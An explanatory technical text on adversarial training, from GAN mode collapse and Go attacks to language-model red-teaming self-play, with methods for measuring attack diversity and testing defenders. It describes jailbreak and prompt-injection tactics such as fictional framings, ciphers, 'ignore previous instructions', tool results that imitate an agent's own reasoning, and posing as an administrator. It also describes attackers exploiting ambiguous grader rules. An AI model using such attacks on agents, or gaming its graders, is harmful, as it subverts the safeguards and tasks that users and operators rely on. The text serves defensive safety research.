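### A nearly optimal objective with few distinct outputs

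Cycling and mode collapse often occur together. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator scores best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another, and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow describes complete collapse as rare but partial collapse as common, with generators producing, for example, many views of the same dog. Language-model attackers are similarly rewarded for repeating whatever currently works.

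A generator can also lack variety when nothing is cycling and the objective is close to its optimum. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove this for any discriminator of limited size. Take a generator that can produce only m images, chosen at random from the real distribution, and that produces each of them equally often. If the discriminator has p parameters, it can't tell this generator from the full distribution by more than ε once m reaches roughly

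$$m \approx \frac{p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants that depend on the loss and on how smoothly the discriminator responds to its parameters. The argument is that a network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different tests. A large enough random sample gives nearly the same result as the full distribution on all of those tests at once, so no setting of the parameters exposes the missing variety.

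Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because its size is the limiting factor. According to the formula, doubling its number of parameters roughly doubles the number of images the generator must be able to produce to pass, and halving ε roughly quadruples that number. But the possible images of human faces are practically unlimited, so a generator could pass even a large discriminator while missing almost all of them.

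The theorem proves that such a generator exists but doesn't show that training will find it. It also concerns a generator meant to match real data, and an attacker in safety training usually has no such target. A reward for successful attacks doesn't require variety, so the attacker could earn the full reward with a single prompt that always worked.

### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for this failure in trained GANs. The number of distinct images a generator can produce can't be counted directly, so they used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, duplicates in a small sample of images can show how many distinct images the generator can produce.

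Their test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often a batch contains a duplicate.

If the generator chooses uniformly from N images, the probability of at least one duplicate is about

$$P \approx 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

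Setting P to one half gives N ≈ s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72s². Arora and Zhang use the rounder figure of s².

Among several GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a standard design called DCGAN produced a duplicate at least half the time in batches of about 400 faces. This suggests that it could generate no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 by a more exact formula. At a batch size of 640, the probability of a duplicate rose to 90%, which corresponds to about 89,000 faces. All three estimates are smaller than the training set. A design called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which implies about a million distinct faces, five times the size of the training set but still far below the variety of real faces.

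A generator trained on CIFAR-10 made images of a requested class. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, half of the batches contained duplicates when the batch size was 500, but for cars and frogs a batch size of 50 was enough. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of how many different images the generator could make, which for cars is only about 2,500, while the dataset contains 6,000. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator had not simply memorised its data, and a check for copied training images would not have revealed the lack of variety.

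Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, which fits the theory. They call this a crude first test, and it varied only the width of one kind of network.

### Counting distinct attacks

The same test works on attack prompts. If half of all batches of 30 prompts contain a near-duplicate and the attacker chooses its attacks uniformly, the formula gives 900/(2 ln 2), or roughly 650 distinct attacks. A training run with 10,000 prompts from this attacker would include each attack about 15 times on average, although the log would look large and varied.

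The estimate is rough with few batches. If 10 out of 20 batches contain a duplicate, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 27% to 73%, which corresponds to between 350 and 1,400 attacks. Even so, these 600 prompts are enough to distinguish hundreds of attacks from tens of thousands.

A sample without duplicates suggests a minimum size for the attacker's repertoire. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses this form of the argument on language models trained on artificial grammars, and concludes that M outputs without a repeat probably come from a set of at least the order of M² possibilities. A batch of 30 prompts without duplicates would rule out only repertoires of fewer than about 150 attacks, while a batch of 300 would rule out those of fewer than about 15,000.

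The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses attacks uniformly. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that Arora and Zhang maintain the test also works for highly uneven distributions, but the result then means something different. If an attacker uses one attack 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 17 prompts will contain that attack at least twice about half the time. The formula would then estimate only about 210 distinct attacks, even though the supply is endless. Unevenness always makes duplicates more common, so the test can understate the number of attacks available, but it detects that the attacker relies heavily on a few. Arora and Zhang regard that concentration as a failure in its own right. For training, detecting it is arguably more useful than counting the available attacks, because the defender learns little from attacks that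 almost never appear.

The test also assumes independent samples. An attacker that reads its previous attempts before writing the next one will break this assumption. For example, it may avoid repeats within a conversation but produce the same ten attacks in every conversation. Drawing each prompt from a separate conversation avoids the problem.

Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder for text than for faces. If an attacker puts 650 different harmful requests into the same cipher, the prompts all have different wording but use the same trick. It is more useful to sample many attacks for one fixed request and count two prompts as duplicates if they use the same trick. The automatic similarity measure also has to flag the right pairs for the reviewer, because any duplicates it misses will make the attacker look more varied. Arora and Zhang had this problem with blurry images, where neither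 the automatic measure nor a person could reliably identify duplicates.

The test can't detect cycling from one batch, which shows the attacker at only one moment. If a developer keeps batches from several points in training, the same similarity measure can compare them. If the prompts from step 900 match those from step 300 but not those from step 600, the attacker has returned to an earlier attack. The developer can then run the old prompts again to check whether the defender has lost its resistance to that attack.

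### Repeated training in Go

In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner, so no judge can misreport whether an attack succeeded. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program in 2024, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs can beat this attacker. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the ring. A human could easily prevent this by capturing the inner group first.

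According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's developer began training against this "cyclic" attack in December 2022. About 0.1% of practice games started from positions where the attack was under way. The updated program beat the original attacker but lost to a retrained version of it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a more thorough defence with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

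Tseng and colleagues tested for cycling by playing every attacker against every version of the defender. With modest search, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers usually beat all the earlier defenders. If the contest had been cycling, some old attack would have started working again. The researchers attribute the defender's continued success against old attackers to its training data, which still included games from every earlier round. The attackers could still beat old defenders even though their own training data no longer included games from earlier rounds.

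Both sides had therefore made real progress against each other, but the final defender was still vulnerable. The table shows how often various attackers beat several defended programs. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and it is already superhuman at 64 visits. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the defender.

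| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

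The fourth row is the closest to a test with a fresh adversary. Its attacker had never played any of the intermediate defenders, but its training began from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before that attacker had discovered the cyclic strategy. The new attacker still found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games.

Its win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, and further training didn't raise it. The original attack had quickly come to work against high levels of search, so the nine rounds gave some protection. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so extra search was not a general solution. The training also appears to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original program beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

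The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which could easily have misled a developer into thinking those defenders were robust. The ninth attacker beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had probably become stuck during training, as happens when a duality-gap estimate starts from an opponent that training cannot improve.

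All nine attackers used the same basic strategy but varied the size and position of the ring and of the group inside it. People barely notice these differences, but they were enough to defeat a program that had trained on thousands of similar games. Learning to resist any one attacker took little computation. Finding new attackers took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so the search for attacks limited how many variations the defender could learn from.

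The network's design was not the main cause. The vision transformer in the last row processes the board differently from KataGo's usual convolutional network, yet the original attacker, without retraining, still beat it in 2.5% of games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe that hybrid as more robust to positions from the original attack but still vulnerable.

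### Opponents from outside the contest

Later experiments in other games and tasks suggest that even a full table of results between the trained players can be misleading. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained card-game agents in a league against earlier copies of themselves and some fixed opponents. Twenty agents then played each other in a playoff, and each also played four outsiders: a random player, a simple rule-based program and two language models. One training recipe did best against all four outsiders but finished near the bottom of the playoff.

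That recipe had given its agents more games against fixed opponents than at least two of the others had. *Alpha-Kitten* suggests that agents that mostly play copies of themselves become good at beating players with similar strategies, which are the players they meet in a playoff. The measurements needed to confirm this were missing for the most similar rival recipe, so the change in ranking is better established than its cause. The change gives developers of language models a reason to keep a few attackers out of training and run them against every saved defender.

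The competition may also contribute nothing. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared a language model trained against an adversary with a control model trained without the competition. On the first 18 test cases, the competitive model seemed to keep about 29% more of its performance under attack, but this advantage disappeared with more data. A judge who did not know which model wrote each argument preferred the competitive model 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties. To check whether the adversary had been too weak, the experimenters replaced it in each round with the latest version of the model. The competitive model and the control then won 32 times each, with 2 ties. Without the control, any improvement during training could have been mistaken for a benefit of competition.

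## Training against a red-teaming model that learns

When two language models train against each other for safety, each round starts with the attacker receiving a goal, such as a harmful request, and writing a prompt meant to achieve it. The defender replies, and a judge scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, so that the attacker writes more prompts like the ones that worked and the defender gives more replies like the ones that scored well.

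A learned attacker can find kinds of attack that no fixed search would cover. But if its reward depends only on success, it has no incentive to explore further once it has found one that works.

### A red-teamer with a fixed target

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained the attacker but not its target, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The attacker, a second copy of Gopher, wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

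Before the attacker was trained, half a million of its questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Training had steered the attacker towards asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply.

Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The 40% result came from the weakest penalty they tested. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries, but they succeeded less often than with the weakest.

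A simple model helps to explain the narrowing. Suppose the attacker uses tactic i with probability pᵢ, that the tactic succeeds with probability sᵢ, and that S is the average success rate over all its attacks. If a softmax turns adjustable scores θᵢ into the probabilities pᵢ, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}=p_i\,(s_i-S)$$

Suppose a fictional framing and a cipher both succeed half the time, but the attacker uses fiction for 60% of its attacks and the cipher for 5%. Its other tactics succeed 10% of the time, so the overall success rate S is 36%. The gradient is 0.084 for fiction and 0.007 for the cipher. Training therefore pushes the attacker twelve times as hard towards fiction, although the cipher works just as well, and this strengthens its early preference.

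Nothing moves the attacker off the tactic it uses most while the defender stays fixed. A defender that learns could make that tactic stop working, which would force the attacker to search for another.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender, with opposing rewards. Liu and colleagues found it critical to scale each role's rewards separately.

Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker alone against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks from both methods into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of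 similarity in meaning.

By the end of training, the attacker trained alone also kept the original request's harmful or harmless intent in only about 60% of its rewrites, so its high success rate partly reflected changes in intent.

Training only the defender failed less visibly. Against a fixed set of attacks, the defender soon reached nearly perfect safety in the training log. But on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, it gave harmful answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play. Both figures are for Qwen2.5-14B with the same additional harmless data. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell a model it can "do anything now", the rates were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

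The model also remained vulnerable to multi-turn attacks after self-play. X-Teaming, which uses a language model to plan an attack across a conversation, succeeded in 66% of cases against the trained 14B model, down from 76% before training.

These comparisons support training against an opponent that learns, but they don't show that both roles should share one model. The attacker in Self-RedTeam differed from the attacker trained alone in two ways: its opponent was learning, and its own weights were also trained to defend.

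### How shared weights can weaken the attacker

When the attacker and defender share one set of weights, every update to the defender also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this can remove the adversarial pressure self-play is supposed to provide.

Let V be the defender's expected reward, and let θ be the shared weights. The defender's update follows a gradient g_D, computed only from the text of its replies. The attacker's update follows g_A, computed only from the text of its prompts, and aims to lower V. The full gradient of V is then g_D − g_A, so a defender update of size η changes the reward by approximately

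$$\Delta V \approx \eta\left(\|g_D\|^2-\langle g_A,g_D\rangle\right)$$

The term ‖g_D‖² comes from better replies. The inner product ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ measures how much the same update improves the attacks. If this product is negative, the update weakens the attacks, and the reward rises more than the better replies account for. For example, if ‖g_D‖² is 1 and the inner product is −0.5, a third of the apparent progress comes from weaker attacks.

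This version differs slightly from the published one. La Malfa and colleagues define the two objectives as exact opposites, so their full gradients would cancel and the model would learn nothing. The argument works when each gradient covers only the text written in its own role, as in their update rule.

The inner product in the formula can be positive or negative, so a defender update could strengthen the attacker as well as weaken it. La Malfa and colleagues expect conflict because, when the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. But any attacker that learns will drop attacks that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. Sharing weights could therefore weaken the attacker in the way they describe, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

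To fix this, they freeze the original model and train two small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. The inner product of the two updates is then zero because they change different weights. The attacker can still influence the defender through the prompts it writes. On the 7B model, each adapter adds 80 to 160 million parameters, or 1% to 2% of the total.

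To compare the two designs, they gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to turn into jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 judged whether the target's answer gave substantial harmful help.

| Attacker | Target | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
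| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The results against the original model are easier to interpret than the cross-play results because both attackers faced the same target. In cross-play, each attacker faced the other method's defender, so a higher number could mean a better attacker or a weaker defender.

Part of the gap at 3B arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving the prompt instead of the prompt itself. Self-RedTeam also updated all of the model's weights, while the new method trained only adapters, one for each role. A control with a single adapter shared by both roles would have separated the effect of using adapters from the effect of training the roles separately.

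The stronger attackers didn't always produce stronger defenders. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded against the 3B defender 72.1% of the time with separate adapters and 88.5% with Self-RedTeam. But Self-RedTeam did slightly better at 7B (72.6% versus 75.6%) and 14B (66.1% versus 70.6%).

### Separate models can still narrow

Separating the attacker from the defender doesn't keep the attacks varied. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained two separate models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of G prompts, and training compares each prompt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

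$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes prompts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If four prompts in a group of 16 succeed and earn 1 each, every success gets an Aᵢ of about 1.73 and every failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone, because a defender facing an untrained attacker soon dominated. The two models then took turns training, with ten updates each. Half of the requests sent to the defender were harmless, and it earned reward for answering those helpfully. GPT-4.1 scored the attacks on whether the defender's answer matched the harmful request and how harmful and detailed the answer was. It also scored how faithful the attacker's prompts were to the request.

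The resulting defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was much safer on most tests. With a 14B attacker, the success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% for HarmBench's jailbreaks and from 85.9% to 21.2% for WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell only from 95.6% to 93.6%. DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%, whereas AdvGame had reduced their success rate on the same model to 10.3%.

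Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the result on DAN was weak because the attacks lacked variety. Their attackers almost always asked for a scene from a thriller or crime novel. To vary the attacks, the researchers tried rewarding token entropy, which measures how unpredictable each next word is. The figures for this test come from attackers trained against a fixed target, a frozen GPT-4.1.

The reward raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but reduced the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The new attacks used documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but nearly all still hid the request inside a fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger reward made the attacker incoherent. A second method kept token entropy steady without lowering the success rate, but left the distance at 0.30. Neither method rewarded the attacker for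 trying a different tactic, so the attacker varied the wording instead.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the narrowing during co-training itself. In three runs, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker trained against Phi-4-mini for 12 rounds, each with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender. After every attacker update, Tava collected eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests kept out of training, and computed

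$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here d_b(u) is the average distance in meaning between the attacks on request b after update u. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is therefore the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remains.

By round 12, ADR had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack broke the original defender rose from 0–4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Hypothetical and fictional framings grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

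Variety fell unevenly. In two of the runs it rose at first, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level within two updates, and one run was still above its starting level at round 4. A developer who checked only once, early on, could have concluded that training was making the attacks more diverse.

Some of the measured drop came from longer prompts, which tend to lie closer together by this measure. Comparing only prompts of similar length gave final values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also ended training after seeing intermediate results, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Since no run used a frozen defender, we can't tell from this experiment whether co-training caused the narrowing of the prompts or slowed it.

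### Attacks learned without examples

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, asked whether a defender trained on a learned attacker's prompts would resist other kinds of attack. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks and told it only to rewrite a harmful request while preserving its intent. Its reward was

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

S_bypass is zero for a refusal and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. I_intent measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Because the two scores are multiplied, the attacker gets little reward for eliciting a detailed answer to some other, harmless question.

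They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning alone taught it to refuse only 48% of them. Its replies to any one prompt were nearly all refusals or nearly all answers, so it could learn little from comparing them. So they collected the best refusals it produced, had another model write refusals for the prompts where it had none, and fine-tuned Llama on both sets and on ordinary harmless conversations.

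The control was the same defender, trained the same way but with prompts from PAIR. The table shows StrongREJECT scores averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests. Scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. TAP searches a tree of rewrites, AutoDAN generates prompts with a genetic search, and PAP uses persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
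|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Across all five attacks, CHASE lowered the average score by 43.2%, and the control, PAIR training, lowered it by 28.6%. The control's average looks better than it should because the control was trained on PAIR prompts and PAIR is one of the five attacks. Without PAIR, the reductions are about 51% for CHASE and 9% for the control. A developer who tested the control only with PAIR would have concluded that it worked very well.

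Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker had discovered basic tricks that many jailbreaks share. The results would also make sense if the defender had simply learned to refuse fiction, because the attacker mostly used fictional framings, which are common among jailbreaks. The defender answered only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, and only 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games. Its conversational score on MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, so that easier test alone would not have revealed the problem.

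The figures in the table come from a single cycle, in which the attacker learned first and then the defender. They support training on learned attacks but provide little evidence on whether repeated competition helps. Two further cycles reduced the defender's average score from 0.27 to 0.16 and then to 0.12.

### GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red applies the same loop to agents that browse, write code and use other tools. OpenAI started it from the weights of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe one iteration as follows:

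1. The system chooses a task and a defender. It might ask the defender to research a question on the web, for example.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, usually in the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender through a query tool, and revises it. It then submits one final version.
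4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The query tool lets GPT-Red learn from failures within a single attempt by returning what the defender did and often how probable each word of the defender's reply was. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over many queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries on independent tries, and the gap widened with more queries.

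### Validity checks on attacks

An attacker with too much freedom can win in ways that no real attacker could, for example by rewriting the user's own instructions. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. Some tasks also require the attack to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a length limit. Ordinary code and language models enforce these rules.

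Jailbreaks need two further checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something like a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks by hand and judged them highly effective, but they give no error rate. In one of their examples, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the reply as a violation, but the attack proved little, even though it met the rules of the contest. They report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

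### The gain from many defenders

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. This was also more likely when the defenders didn't learn, and attackers trained this way did worse against models they hadn't trained on.

OpenAI responded by training against many defenders at once, including models with different strengths. Suppose each of nine defenders has a weakness that the right tactic exploits 80% of the time, but a given tactic works against only two of them. An attacker that always uses the same tactic succeeds in about 18% of its attempts across all nine. One that first probes the defender and then picks a suitable tactic could reach 80% against every defender, so the attacker does better by keeping several tactics and learning when to use each.

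Wallace and colleagues tested for this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replaying each attack that beat one defender on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker tailored them to individual defenders. But an attacker with only one trick for each defender would produce the same result. The evidence that the attacker varied its attacks against any one defender comes from reading samples, and Wallace and colleagues publish no diversity score comparable to Tava's.

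The evidence for training against an attacker that learns is stronger. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained defenders to obey a system prompt when later messages contradicted it. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender.

GPT-Red's attacks also became more elaborate. Early in training, its attacks were instructions to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote tool results that imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender acted on them as its own. GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training tasks, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50.

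Few developers could afford a run as large as GPT-Red's. Smaller teams can still train a red-teaming model against several defenders, using earlier checkpoints and openly available models as some of them.

### Why a falling attack success rate is ambiguous

As with a fixed search, the attack success rate in the training log may fall because the attacker has become weaker or because the defender has become stronger. La Malfa and colleagues saw some adapters collapse into producing long rows of exclamation marks, and any defender would look safe against such an attacker. The rate may also fall because the defender has learned to block only the tactic the attacker uses most.

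Some drops in the attacker's success rate are a normal part of training. In Wallace and colleagues' runs, the rate fell each time the defender learned to block a class of attacks, then recovered as the attacker found another. A developer who stopped training at one of these low points would have recorded the defender's best score just before the next class of attacks appeared.

The rate can also mislead by rising while the defender's answers become less useful to attackers. Over three cycles of CHASE, the share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but the average StrongREJECT score of the same attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers had become vaguer and less convincing.

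The change in success rate is easier to interpret when we split it in two. Let s(A, D) be the success rate of attacker A against defender D, with subscripts 1 and 2 for an earlier and a later checkpoint. Then

$$s(A_2,D_2)-s(A_1,D_1)=\big[s(A_1,D_2)-s(A_1,D_1)\big]+\big[s(A_2,D_2)-s(A_1,D_2)\big]$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the defender, and the second measures the effect of changing the attacker. The log contains only s(A₁, D₁) and s(A₂, D₂), so the developer has to run the old attacker against the new defender (s(A₁, D₂)) to separate the two effects.

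### Playing every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint

Cross-play between checkpoints extends this idea to the whole run. The developer saves both models at regular intervals and tests every saved attacker against every saved defender. The table below uses invented numbers and shows only the first and last checkpoints from three runs.

| Attacker | Defender | Run where the defender improved | Run where the attacker weakened | Run where the defender forgot |
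|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Last | Last | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First | Last | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Last | First | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The log would show the same fall in attack success rate, from 40% to 10%, whether the defender improved, the attacker weakened, or the defender forgot how to resist earlier attacks. If the defender improved, old attacks stop working. If the attacker weakened, old attacks work as well as before, and the last attacker does badly even against the first defender. If the defender forgot, the last attacker is still strong, but old attacks succeed again. Testing the checkpoints in between shows when the change happened and whether the models are cycling.

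Wallace and colleagues ran this test on an instruction-following task. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender checkpoint, so in that experiment the attacker had not weakened or adapted only to its latest opponent.

The check takes little computation if the attacker writes each prompt in a single try. With ten checkpoints of each model and 100 prompts per attacker, the developer generates 1,000 attacks and 10,000 replies. An attacker that queries the defender has to run again for every pairing, because reusing its stored prompts would measure only how well old attacks transfer. With 100 prompts, a measured success rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 17%, so small differences between neighbouring cells may be sampling noise.

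These attackers all come from the same run and may miss the same weaknesses. The nine attackers in the Go experiment all used one basic strategy, and a newly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games.

### Replaying attacks on other defenders

Stored attacks can also show whether the attacker adapts to its opponent. The developer sends the attacks that beat one defender, unchanged, to other defenders. If they often fail, that suggests the attacker tailored them to the first defender, while wide success suggests it relies on a few general tricks.

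Measuring transfer between defenders works only if they are about equally robust. Attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, mostly because those models were weak. Rerunning the attacks that succeeded against each defender on that same defender gives a useful baseline, because replies vary from one sample to the next. If only 70% of attacks work a second time on the same defender, a 60% success rate on another shows almost complete transfer.

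### Tracking diversity during training

A developer can track the variety of attacks by giving every attacker checkpoint the same requests and the same number of tries, as Tava did. The requests should stay out of training, and the untrained attacker's variety is the baseline. The developer should report variety together with success against a frozen defender, because an attacker that writes random text would score very high on variety.

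No single measure of attack variety is enough. By the end of Tava's runs, more than a third of the variety had gone, but only 13% to 21% of the sampled attacks counted as near-duplicates. A birthday-paradox test that looked for close copies could therefore have missed much of the narrowing. Token entropy did not reveal the narrowing in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. La Malfa and colleagues found that attacks from their two methods were about equally close together in meaning, although they differed in wording and length.

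Counting tactics comes closest to measuring what the defender needs to learn, and it shows differences that an average distance hides. Tava's first and third runs both had an ADR of 0.63 at the final check. Hypothetical framings made up 79% of the last update's successful attacks in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other tactics accounted for most of the rest. The tactic labels came from automatically comparing each attack with seven short descriptions, so a person should read a sample, especially of attacks that combine several tactics.

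If the attacks become less varied while succeeding more often, the developer can add defenders that resist the most common tactic or reward attacks that differ from earlier ones. Adding jailbreaks from other sources to the training protects the defender even if the attacker's range stays narrow. As a more modest precaution, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the version of the defender saved when the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting it to a narrow set of attacks.

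### Training a fresh adversary

Cross-play and replay can use only the attacks found during training. The developer can run a test that doesn't depend on the training history by freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it from scratch. If the new attacker succeeds far more often than the final co-trained attacker, the co-trained attacker had stalled.

Training an attacker of moderate size is practical on a single machine. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14B attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1 for 200 steps on a machine with four A100 GPUs. The attacker's success rate with a single prompt rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. With several turns of conversation, it reached 90.0%.

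A fresh attacker can also fail because its early attacks succeed too rarely for it to learn from them. Suppose its untrained attacks succeed 0.5% of the time and it writes 16 for each request. If the attempts are independent, about 92% of these groups of 16 will contain no success, and with a pass-or-fail reward, those groups provide no training signal under GRPO. The final success rate would be near zero, as it would be against a truly robust defender.

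Training the same attacker against the original, undefended model shows whether the training method works at all. A graded reward also helps, because it can distinguish a firm refusal from a partial answer. If the attacker still finds no successes, it can train on the undefended model first and then on the finished one. This makes it slightly less fresh, but it still took no part in the adversarial training that produced the defender.

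The new attacker should get at least as much training as the old one, in several runs with different random seeds. Comparing the tactics from these runs with those in the training data is useful even when the success rate is low. If the defender loses 5% of the time to a familiar fictional framing, it may need more of the same training. But if those losses come from a tactic the old attacker never used, more rounds against that attacker might never have exposed the gap.

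## Testing whether an unwanted trait is gone or only hidden

A fresh adversary is also the main check when the training adversary is a small classifier that reads a model's representations. The developer wants to remove some information and counts training as successful when the classifier can no longer detect it. But the classifier may fail either because the information is gone or because the model now stores it in a form that this classifier can't read.

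### Domain-adversarial training and gradient reversal

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed domain-adversarial training in 2015 to help a network trained on data from one source (a "domain") work on data from another. An encoder h turns each input x into a list of numbers h(x), its representation. A task classifier c uses the representation to predict a label y that the developer cares about. An adversary a uses it to predict an attribute z that the developer wants to hide, such as which hospital supplied a scan. The objectives are

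$$\min_{a}\; L\big(a(h(x)),z\big),\qquad \min_{h,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(a(h(x)),z\big)$$

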